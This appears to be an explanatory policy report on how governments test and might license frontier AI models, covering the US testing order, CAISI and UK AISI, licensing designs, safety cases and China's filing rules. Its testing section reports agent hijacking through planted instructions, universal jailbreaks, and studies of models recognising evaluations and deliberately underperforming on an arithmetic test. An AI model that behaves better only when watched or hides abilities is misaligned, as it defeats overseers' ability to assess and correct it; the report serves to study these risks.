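The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer one week and stay within the framework. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer gave the full 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for a month, officials would have about two months' notice of the public release, but the order does not guarantee that testers would keep their access for the second month.

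Nothing in the order delays a model that scores badly or penalises a developer that does not take part. Under Section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only what officials can do under this section. It leaves their other powers in place, including the export controls they used against Anthropic that month.

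The order also moved the work away from CAISI, which it did not mention. It put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge and had them consult the Commerce Department through NIST. Some officials complained that the new group would duplicate CAISI's work. The administration finished the framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

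Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that critics fear the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry, and that others expect being closer to the president to bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

### What the testers have found

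The best-documented American finding concerns ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 to browse the web and operate software for its users. CAISI's testers found two new security flaws in it. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but the testers bypassed those protections by *hijacking* the agent, which means planting instructions in material that it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The product was already on the market by the time OpenAI fixed the flaws, which it did within one business day of the report.

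UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, in work covering ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Testers from UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also attacked early versions of the filters that screen the inputs and outputs of Anthropic's models. They found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any forbidden question. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching that one vulnerability.

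These accounts come from the developers, who like to appear cooperative and may leave out the reports they ignored. UK AISI's own *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is more independent. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for biological questions in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later. No single developer could have published that comparison, because each has full access only to its own models. The safeguards had clearly improved, but seven hours of work would probably not deter a group that wanted a biological weapon.

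CAISI can also test models from developers that have signed no agreement with it, provided they publish their models' parameters. In September 2025 it reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on the American models. CAISI had a mandate to assess America's competitors, so its choice of comparisons deserves some caution, but the gaps are too large for that choice to explain.

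The recent system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This count could understate CAISI's work, since some of its results may be classified.

Most of the known findings led to useful repairs, which are probably the main reason developers keep inviting the testers back. These repairs are weaker evidence of what would happen if a test showed that a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed.

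### What the tests miss

A test is good evidence only if the model behaves as it would in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for human judges.

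A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic investigated this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025, by suppressing patterns inside the model that were associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so some of its good conduct had apparently depended on recognising that it was being tested.

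A model can also hide an ability. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test. Its accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent when it read a document, planted by the researchers, warning that a score above 50 percent would lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. Because the document was planted, the experiment shows that a model can hide an ability but not how often one would. In this case the secrecy of the White House scheme helps, since a model cannot aim just below a threshold it has never seen.

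Results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a weak test can make an agent look safer than it is. In January 2025 CAISI, under its earlier name, described an experiment in which testers tried to hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the best of the new attacks they designed for that model succeeded 81 percent of the time. Just repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent.

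Tests can underestimate a model's dangerous abilities. A model may fail a hacking task by itself but pass it with better software tools or when allowed to reason for longer, and IFP points out that finding the best setup takes experimentation. A poor score therefore shows only what one team could get the model to do in the time it had, and attackers may have longer than 30 days.

The largest gap is in models that developers use only internally. The order ties early access to a planned release, so it may never cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved an unreleased model. CAISI has examined some unreleased models, but only because their developers agreed.

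OpenAI has conceded that governments may not learn enough from tests triggered by a model's release. In a blueprint for federal law published in June 2026, it proposed adding regular outside assessments of internal models. These would have to measure how much a model can speed up the building of its successors and whether people could lose control of it, but no agreed method exists for measuring either.

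### Staff, money and legal access

New York's DIGIT and the European Commission's AI Office also supervise frontier developers. Each bases its work on a law, while UK AISI and CAISI base theirs on technical skill.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | AI Office (EU) | DIGIT (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Less than a third of UK AISI's total (July 2026) | More than 125, including lawyers and economists (2025) | – |
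| Annual budget | £66 million (2025) | About $15 million (fiscal 2026) | Part of the Commission's budget | Running costs charged to large developers |
| Pay for technical staff | Up to £145,000 (2025) | $195,200 at the top of the ordinary federal scale (2025) | EU staff scales | State scales |
| Legal right of access | None | None | Documents and, in some cases, the model itself | Documents and reports |

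The British figures come from UK AISI's website and job advertisements, and the AI Office's staff count comes from the Commission. The figures for CAISI's budget and pay come from IFP, and the staff comparison comes from Transformer. It is too early to judge DIGIT's staff.

CAISI's $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The Associated Press counts only the money from Congress, so it puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer puts it at roughly one-sixth. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. IFP calculates that $26 million would pay for basic evaluations and little else, and that CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability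 and Security* proposes a larger body that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up. Both organisations are arguing for more money, but even IFP's $26 million, the lowest of their figures, is about 1.7 times what CAISI has.

Pay is a problem in both Britain and the United States. The best-paid British testers and American officials at the top of the ordinary federal scale both earn about $190,000. In 2025, Anthropic advertised research engineer jobs with salaries starting above $300,000, not including shares. CAISI can pay some senior people more than the ordinary scale under special rules, and it has recruited well despite the gap. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment work at OpenAI.

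Staff hired from AI developers may favour their old firm or hope to return to it. Rules that keep them out of decisions about a former employer would help. The White House went further in April 2026 and removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer attributes the move partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

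Only the AI Office can require a developer to give it access to a model. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand documents. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies or if it is investigating a systemic risk. A developer that refuses faces the same scale of fines as for breaching its other duties. The office may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and in 2025 the Commission advertised a contract of about €9 million for technical help. But the office could enforce these powers only from August 2026, and the Act does not require developers to wait for the office's findings before releasing a model.

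To check developers' claims without their consent, a government would need both the staff to test models, which Britain has, and the right to demand a test, which the EU has.

### Thirty releases a year

How many testers a government needs depends on how many models arrive and how long each one takes. On average,

models under test = releases per year × days per test ÷ 365

With 30 covered releases a year and 30 days of testing for each, the average number of models being tested at once is 30 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 2.5. The figure of 30 releases is an assumption, but it is not far from the rate at CAISI, which completed about two evaluations a month between its first agreements and May 2026. If either the number of releases or the length of the tests doubles, the average becomes 4.9, and if both double, it becomes 9.9.

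An office staffed for the average workload would often be overwhelmed, because releases do not arrive at even intervals. The table below assumes that releases come at random and that each team can test one model at a time. The third column shows how often an office with five teams would have more than five models to test at once. The fourth shows how many teams it would need to have such shortages less than 5 percent of the time. The last column assumes eight people per team and uses IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads.

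| Workload | Average under test | Time when five teams are too few | Teams needed | Annual staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 releases, 30 days each | 2.5 | 4% | 5 | $14 million |
| 60 releases, 30 days each | 4.9 | 37% | 9 | $25 million |
| 30 releases, 60 days each | 4.9 | 37% | 9 | $25 million |
| 60 releases, 60 days each | 9.9 | 93% | 15 | $42 million |

Even the first row would use nearly all of CAISI's budget, leaving almost nothing for computing or for writing new tests, which IFP expects to cost more than running them. If the workload doubles, an office with five teams goes from rarely having a shortage to having one more than a third of the time. Real releases probably cluster more than random ones, because competitors watch each other and often launch within days of one another.

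A larger office copes better with bunching because teams having a quiet week can help those having a busy one, so four times the work needs only three times the teams. Officials could reduce the staff needed further by giving only a brief check to models that differ little from ones they have already tested. The calculation also assumes that any team can test any model, which is optimistic when one model needs a chemist and the next a specialist in network attacks.

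The government's early access under the June order ends after 30 days, so a longer test would not lengthen the queue. A test that needs 60 days would be half finished when the developer starts sharing the model with its partners.

### When the testers run out of time

OpenAI's blueprint would go further than the order by requiring a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models reach the public. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

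Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines this plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She concludes that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The table supports this conclusion. With five teams and the lightest workload, nearly every model would get its full test. If releases doubled and the budget stayed the same, many models would be released partly tested or untested, mostly those launched in the busiest weeks. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement without amending the law, by holding the budget flat as releases increase.

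The Associated Press reports that the American government's capacity to check AI systems has not kept pace with what they can do. IFP gives the example of CISA, the agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, which still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it.

The record of the two testing bodies suggests that governments can test advanced models well despite low pay and small budgets. UK AISI is about three years old and pays perhaps half of what its staff could earn elsewhere, yet it regularly finds faults that developers then repair. CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent on a smaller budget than many university departments have. Governments also have few firms to cover. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, so the state needs dozens of good testers, perhaps a hundred or so, while drug and aviation regulators need thousands.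 By IFP's comparison, even $42 million is half the price of one F-35 fighter.

More money would do less to improve the tests themselves. Khan points out that there are no accepted ways to measure loss of control or AI systems that improve their own successors. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop these measurements with the companies whose models it tests. CAISI needs the companies' knowledge, but a developer that helps write a test can steer it towards what its models do well. Khan suggests publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. More staff would help with all of this, but more funding would not guarantee a test that a model cannot recognise.

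A capable tester may also lack influence. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted it, but Transformer reports that the results had little effect and that the president's advisers and several business leaders fought over the decision. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but some of its staff are close to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, for example, also advises the prime minister on AI.

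Khan proposes changing what happens after a missed deadline. Congress could match CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations, or give it a limited extension in place of an automatic release. An extension would put some of the burden of delay on developers, giving them a reason to lobby for a better-staffed CAISI. It would also let a slow or hostile administration hold up a harmless model, so the law would have to cap the extension, perhaps at a single 30-day period. Without a cap, developers could not release a covered model until the government had finished testing it, which would amount to a licensing requirement.

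## Licensing: permission before training or release

Under a licensing law, a developer may not release a frontier model until an agency gives permission. Stricter versions also require permission to train one. If the agency is slow, the developer has to wait, which it would not have to do under OpenAI's blueprint. No American law requires such a licence for frontier models. Sam Altman, several senators and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, supported the idea in 2023. Matheny told the Senate that "we need a licensing regime".

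In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) would reserve licences for the riskiest models, and only if other rules looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified. They describe two kinds of licence. A *deployment licence*, like drug approval, requires the developer to meet safety standards before offering the model widely. A *development licence* comes earlier and might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training starts.

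Anderljung and colleagues would consider adding the development licence because someone could steal a model before its release. Developers also have paid testers try unreleased models and use the models in-house, sometimes with no plan to sell them. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model, supports this argument.

A government could introduce such a system gradually, as Belfield proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Developers would at first only have to notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might have to wait for approval, as rocket operators do before a launch. Release rules would tighten in the same way, first requiring developers to share test results and later requiring them to get authorisation. A company that refused to take part could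 not buy advanced chips in the quantities that frontier training requires. Belfield admits that his plan loses much of its appeal if better algorithms make those quantities unnecessary.

### From application to licence

The most detailed design is in Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024). He adapts the process the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new types of aircraft, and imagines a similar agency for AI.

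A developer needs permission to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Officials could also require permission for a smaller model with an unusual design. Before training, the developer describes the model and its data and forecasts how capable it will be at several points during training, with a margin of error. These forecasts determine how strong the safeguards and the data centre's security must be. A board of officials and independent experts then decides whether training may begin.

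The developer has good reason to forecast accurately. If it overestimates the model's abilities, it pays for security it does not need, and if it underestimates them, the board may halt the training. For example, the board could step in if a model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training and was still improving fast. This would warn officials during training, which no release test can do. But developers can forecast average performance more accurately than particular abilities, and Salvador concedes that the usual methods may not predict an ability that appears suddenly.

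While the model trains, the agency lists the requirements for its release and the developer plans a test for each. Training takes months, so much of this work need not delay the release. The developer then runs the tests. The agency gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests without saying in advance which ones, and adds some of its own. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can supply more evidence, change the model or ask for a narrower licence. Changing the model means repeating many of the tests, so the developer may prefer a narrower licence.

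The licence states how the developer may deploy the model and makes any other deployment illegal. It can also require monitoring and a procedure for shutting the model down. The licence doesn't need regular renewal, but the developer has to report incidents and retest the model when new tools might make it more powerful. The developer can fix a safety fault without taking the model off the market if it notifies the agency, which may ask it to repeat some tests. Inspectors visit the developer, and the agency can impose fines or suspend or revoke the licence. The FAA used a comparable power in January 2024, when it grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft after a panel blew off one in flight.

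Cheating would be hard to prevent. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned the truth when an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told them. An AI developer could submit one model and deploy another, or secretly use an unlicensed model in-house. Salvador considers such cheating one of the most serious obstacles to his plan. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them could similarly mislead the agency, even if its developer were honest.

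### The safety case

Some requirements are easy to check because they specify a score on a particular test. Others, such as "the model will not help a novice make a pathogen", are too broad for any single test. For these, the developer would submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Builders and operators of nuclear plants already write safety cases.

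Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The main claim stands at the top, the narrower claims that support it branch out below, and each branch ends in evidence. Salvador suggests a standard notation for such trees, which engineers have used for submarines, railways and air traffic control. A simplified case for the pathogen requirement might look like this:

- **Main claim:** releasing the model to the public will not give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen.
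- **Supporting claim 1:** the safeguards stop users from getting the dangerous answers. *Evidence:* expert testers spent a set number of hours trying to get past them and failed.
- **Supporting claim 2:** nobody can remove the safeguards. *Evidence:* the parameters stay on the developer's servers, and outside specialists have tested the security.
- **Supporting claim 3:** the developer will notice and stop repeated attempts. *Evidence:* monitors caught a known share of simulated attackers.

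The board can challenge any branch of the argument. UK AISI's jailbreaks would have refuted the first branch for every system it had tested by the end of 2025. The developer would then have to rely more on monitoring or show that the model lacked the knowledge.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) sorts arguments for a model's safety into four types. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could cause one, or that other AI systems, themselves trustworthy, judge it to be safe. The first type is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models improve. Developers must then rely on arguments about controls and behaviour, for which the evidence is much weaker.

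A safety case at least shows officials which assumptions a developer is making. Its main weakness is that the developer decides what to put in the tree, and the tree will leave out any threat that nobody thought of. Salvador would look for missing threats by inviting public comment and consulting other agencies. He also warns that a list of very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety.

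### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

The United States began licensing drugs after a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The company selling it had tested its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. A 1938 law made manufacturers submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required proof that new drugs work.

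| | What the regulator can measure | How long approval takes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (FDA) | Whether patients who take the drug do better than those who do not, and how often side effects occur | 6 to 10 months, after years of trials | Application fee of about $4.7 million (fiscal 2026); typically about $19 million for each main trial |
| Aircraft (FAA) | Physical performance, such as the rate of climb after an engine fails | 5 to 9 years for a new type | No reliable figure separate from the cost of development |
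| Nuclear plants (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | Temperatures and pressures in an accident; estimated frequency of damage to the core | About 6 years for NuScale's small reactor design | More than $500 million for NuScale to prepare its application |
| Frontier models (proposed) | Scores on tests of particular abilities; hours needed to get past safeguards | Unknown; Salvador would do much of the work during training | Unknown |

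The FAA estimated the aircraft times itself, and NuScale reported its own costs. NuScale's approval, which became final in 2023, covered only the reactor's design, not construction. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

An AI regulator has no limit for loss of control over a model that is comparable to the precise limits used in aviation and nuclear power. The FAA requires that a twin-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet be able to climb at a gradient of 1.2 percent with one engine out, and that emergency lights work for at least 10 minutes after a crash landing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a calculation showing that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F if the reactor lost its coolant.

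Drugs are a more encouraging comparison, because the FDA can approve one without anyone knowing exactly how it works. It needs a trial with a measurable outcome and patients who resemble future users. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of patients.) By the same rule, a million test conversations with an AI model without a disaster would show only that the rate was probably below 3 in a million. At that rate, a service that handled a billion conversations could still have 3,000 disasters. Attackers also choose their questions deliberately, so testers would learn little about attacks from a random sample.

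Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn against applying drug approval to AI simplistically. Carpenter says the fit is poor partly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and risks may spread from one system to others. A model is harder to define than a pill because it has no fixed formula.

The older regulators also have worse records than supporters of licensing suggest. Salvador writes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in two crashes of the 737 MAX, an aircraft the FAA had certified. He acknowledges that Boeing had persuaded the FAA to waive one requirement for the aircraft and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. Requiring approval probably prevents many accidents, but the regulator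 still depends on what the company tells it.

### When a review is worth the delay

A simple calculation shows how dangerous releases would have to be for a licensing review to pay. The figures here are illustrative. A review is worth its cost if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that a release is dangerous, *q* is the chance that the review catches a dangerous release, *H* is the harm it would otherwise do, and *C* is the cost of delay.

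Suppose delay costs $20 million a day, the daily revenue of a product earning $7.3 billion a year. A 30-day review then costs $600 million. If a dangerous release would do $10 billion of harm, *p* × *q* must exceed 6 percent for the review to be worthwhile. If it would do $100 billion of harm, the threshold falls to 0.6 percent. The threshold rises in proportion to the length of the review.

| Length of review | Cost of delay | *p* × *q* needed if the harm is $10 billion | *p* × *q* needed if the harm is $100 billion |
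|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $0.6 billion | 6% | 0.6% |
| 90 days | $1.8 billion | 18% | 1.8% |
| 300 days, about as long as a standard drug review | $6 billion | 60% | 6% |
| 5 years, the low end for a new aircraft type | $36.5 billion | Impossible | 36.5% |

Each of these percentages is the chance that a release is dangerous multiplied by the chance that a review would catch it. If a 30-day review would catch only half of dangerous releases, 12 percent of releases would have to be dangerous for licensing to break even in the $10 billion case, or 1.2 percent in the $100 billion case. With 30 releases a year, the number assumed earlier for testing, reviews would have to prevent nearly two $10 billion disasters every year, or one $100 billion disaster every five and a half years. The $10 billion scenario seems implausible on the record so far, but the $100 billion one is at least arguable,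 so the argument for licensing depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome could be.

The sum leaves out a good deal about both the costs and the benefits of review. It counts only lost revenue as the cost of delay, but some customers would keep paying for the old model, and others would lose benefits worth far more to them than the price. It also omits the cost of running the agency and the losses from wrongly refusing safe models. If a foreign rival released an equally dangerous model the next week, the review would have prevented less harm than the sum assumes.

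The calculation also leaves out some points in favour of licensing. Developers who expect a review may build safer models, even if the agency never refuses one. The calculation treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion, but most people would pay extra to avoid the larger disaster, especially if nobody could undo it. And because the developer pays for the delay while strangers suffer most of the harm, a developer doing this calculation for itself would choose too little review.

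The hardest problem is that nobody knows *p*. Carpenter describes the uncertainty about AI harms as "Knightian", after the economist Frank Knight, meaning there is no sound basis for putting odds on them. Working the calculation backwards is still useful, because it shows what someone must believe about *p* to support a review of a given length.

### The dispute over licensing

Supporters of licensing argue that some harms are too serious to regulate only after they happen. The US government created the FAA only after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that waiting for a disaster could be fatal with a system more intelligent than people, because there might be no chance to recover. Stanford HAI argues, however, that a licensing agency could take years to set up and might make the public less safe by impeding useful safety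 research. Anderljung and colleagues partly agree. They warn against regulating too early and want governments to invest first in standards and expert staff.

Licensing also depends less on developers' goodwill. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), drug companies have a strong motive to comply because they cannot sell a drug without approval, while rich technology firms treat fines as a routine expense. California's low maximum fine supports the comparison. The public may also favor licensing. Anderljung and colleagues cite American polls in which 52 percent supported approval before release for certain AI systems in January 2022 and 70 percent did in a later survey.

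The most damaging objection is that there is no agreed standard for a safe model, as Guha and colleagues pointed out. Salvador's answer is to start with broad principles and replace them with precise rules as the agency learns. The FAA does something similar when an aircraft has features that its rules do not cover. It wrote 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380, but it was adding them to a rulebook that took decades to write. An AI agency would decide its first cases almost entirely by judgment.

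Opponents, including Stanford HAI, also say that licensing would protect large companies from competition. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who favour light regulation of technology, attacked licensing in an essay on "The Problem with AI Licensing". The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes the essay alongside supporters' views. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and propose subsidies for small firms. Salvador considers the burden on small firms a minor problem and worries more that licensing might make the United States lose its lead over other countries.

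Salvador is mostly right about start-ups, because few could afford to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. But the largest companies could still shape the standards, since they employ most of the people who understand the tests. Anderljung and colleagues suggest ways to limit this, such as a waiting period before officials can work for companies they have regulated.

An agency with a veto could also use it to reward a president's friends. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in 2026 that "no one knows" what had made recently withheld models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It said the White House's handling of them might amount to an "FDA for AI" in practice. Supporters of licensing can answer that this is an argument for a proper licensing law, with published standards and a right of appeal. AI Now similarly argues that rules set in advance are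 more predictable for companies than case-by-case intervention. That answer is reasonable, but a statute with vague standards would still leave officials plenty of room for favouritism.

Licensing would be hardest on *open models*, whose parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall those copies, so Salvador would test an open model after the kinds of further training that users could do themselves, including training that removes its safeguards. Few highly capable open models would be likely to pass. Matheny sees this as part of the purpose, and told the Senate that the most capable models should not be "freely shared around the world". But the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), which Mozilla organised and the AI researcher Yann LeCun signed, warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power and argued that openness helps outsiders find faults. Outsiders do find faults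 in open models, but the developer cannot repair copies that other people already hold.

### Prior restraint and delegation

Developers would probably challenge a licensing law in court as a *prior restraint*, a government measure that stops speech before it happens. Judges presume that most such measures violate the First Amendment. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart found no proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage."

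Whether this doctrine applies depends first on whether a model is speech. Mark and Scher, who work for organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other, but probably not a model's parameters, which no human can read. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of State*, in which a researcher challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption software. He won because he used the code to communicate ideas. The decision no longer binds any court, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech.

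Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a model's output as the protected speech of the person using it. Legal scholars disagree. Peter Salib argues that the output is not protected speech, while Eugene Volokh emphasises readers' rights. If Volokh's view prevailed, refusing to license a model would restrict readers as well as the developer.

Even if the First Amendment does apply, courts treat a permit system more gently than a ban on publication. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that such a system needs:

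- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- a right to take the decision to court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A court would be stricter if the agency judged a model by the content of its output, as in a test of whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon. The government might then have to show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. They think the precedent would help with biological weapons, but accept that some judges may find loss of control too abstract.

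Mark and Scher also anticipate two objections. A language model's whole function is to produce expression, so it may be impossible to regulate what the model does without regulating the content of its output. Safety training can also have side effects, such as changing a model's political slant. They reply that the purpose is to prevent dangerous conduct, and that better training methods could reduce the side effects. This reply is convincing for weapons, but much less so for Salvador's design, which would also set requirements on misinformation and bias. Leaving those requirements out would give the law a better chance of surviving a legal challenge.

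The second constitutional problem is delegation. Congress can let an agency write rules, but must give it an "intelligible principle" to follow. Under the *major questions doctrine*, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of its powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license frontier models. President Biden based his reporting order on the Defense Production Act, but that law is mainly for securing supplies and would be a weak basis for keeping a model off the market, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

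The agency would then have to keep its rules up to date. White House review of an important rule can take up to 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days, and a second review up to 90 more days. Together these steps can take as long as eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability halves over roughly the same period. Congress could exempt the agency from White House review, and the ordinary procedure already has exceptions for military matters and emergencies.

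Courts can also strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency cannot justify it with evidence, so the missing technical standard is a legal weakness too. Salvador suggests broad principles for the early years, which would be the easiest rules to write but also the easiest to challenge. A licence limited to biological weapons and cyberattacks, for which usable tests exist, would have a better chance in court, but it would not cover the loss of control that Mark and Scher fear most.

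## China's filing system: a register that works as a permit

China already requires something close to a licence for chatbots, although its rules call it *bei'an* (putting something on record), usually translated as "filing" or "registration". A company that wants to offer generative AI to the Chinese public must file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. In practice, the company then waits until officials are satisfied with how the model behaves.

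### The algorithm filing and the generative AI filing

The older of China's two filings dates from March 2022 and covers algorithms that decide what people see online. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, lists news feeds, short-video recommendations, search rankings and online shops among the services covered. A company must file if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which is a loose test. Within ten working days after launch, it must report its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. The algorithm filing therefore began as a record of services already running.

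In January 2023 China extended the filing requirement to software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people. Both the company offering the service and the company supplying the technology must file. Baidu has two entries for its Ernie model, one for its consumer app and website and one for products sold to businesses.

The rules for generative AI followed in August 2023. Article 17 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or Interim Measures, requires a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 rules. This changed little on paper, but according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by a pseudonymous contributor, Bit Wise, officials set up a second and much tougher procedure beside the old one. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it between April and June 2024. One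 of them said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later". The lawyers sometimes contradicted each other and the procedure kept changing, so the article's general description of the procedure is more reliable than the details.

Companies that build on somebody else's filed model have a lighter route, called registration.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | App registration |
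|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Public services that recommend, rank or synthesise content | Public services running on a model that the company trained, fine-tuned or hosts itself | Public services that call a filed model through its developer's interface |
| Who reviews it | Provincial and central CAC | Provincial and central CAC | Provincial CAC |
| Testing | The company's self-assessment | The company's own tests, then the officials' | Mostly relies on the filed model |
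| Usual time | 2 to 5 months or more | 3 to 6 months | 2 to 3 months |

The times are approximate and come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a website about AI compliance. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, by AppInChina, a company that sells help with the process, explains who needs which route.

### From self-test to filing number

A company in Beijing that fine-tunes a model and wants to open a chatbot to the public would normally complete the algorithm filing first. Bit Wise describes this filing as largely a formality. For the generative AI filing, the company has to test its model against a technical standard. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version in 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654, now sets the requirements.

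The checks begin with the training data. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes how developers filter out illegal content at several stages, starting before they collect the data and ending with a check on a sample. Developers also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that some of these risks, such as bias and leaks of personal data, are familiar abroad, while others concern answers about China's political system and history.

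Under the 2024 version from TC260, the company puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The company also keeps two other banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the model may refuse no more than 15 (5 percent) of 300 questions drawn from the second bank. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every awkward question.

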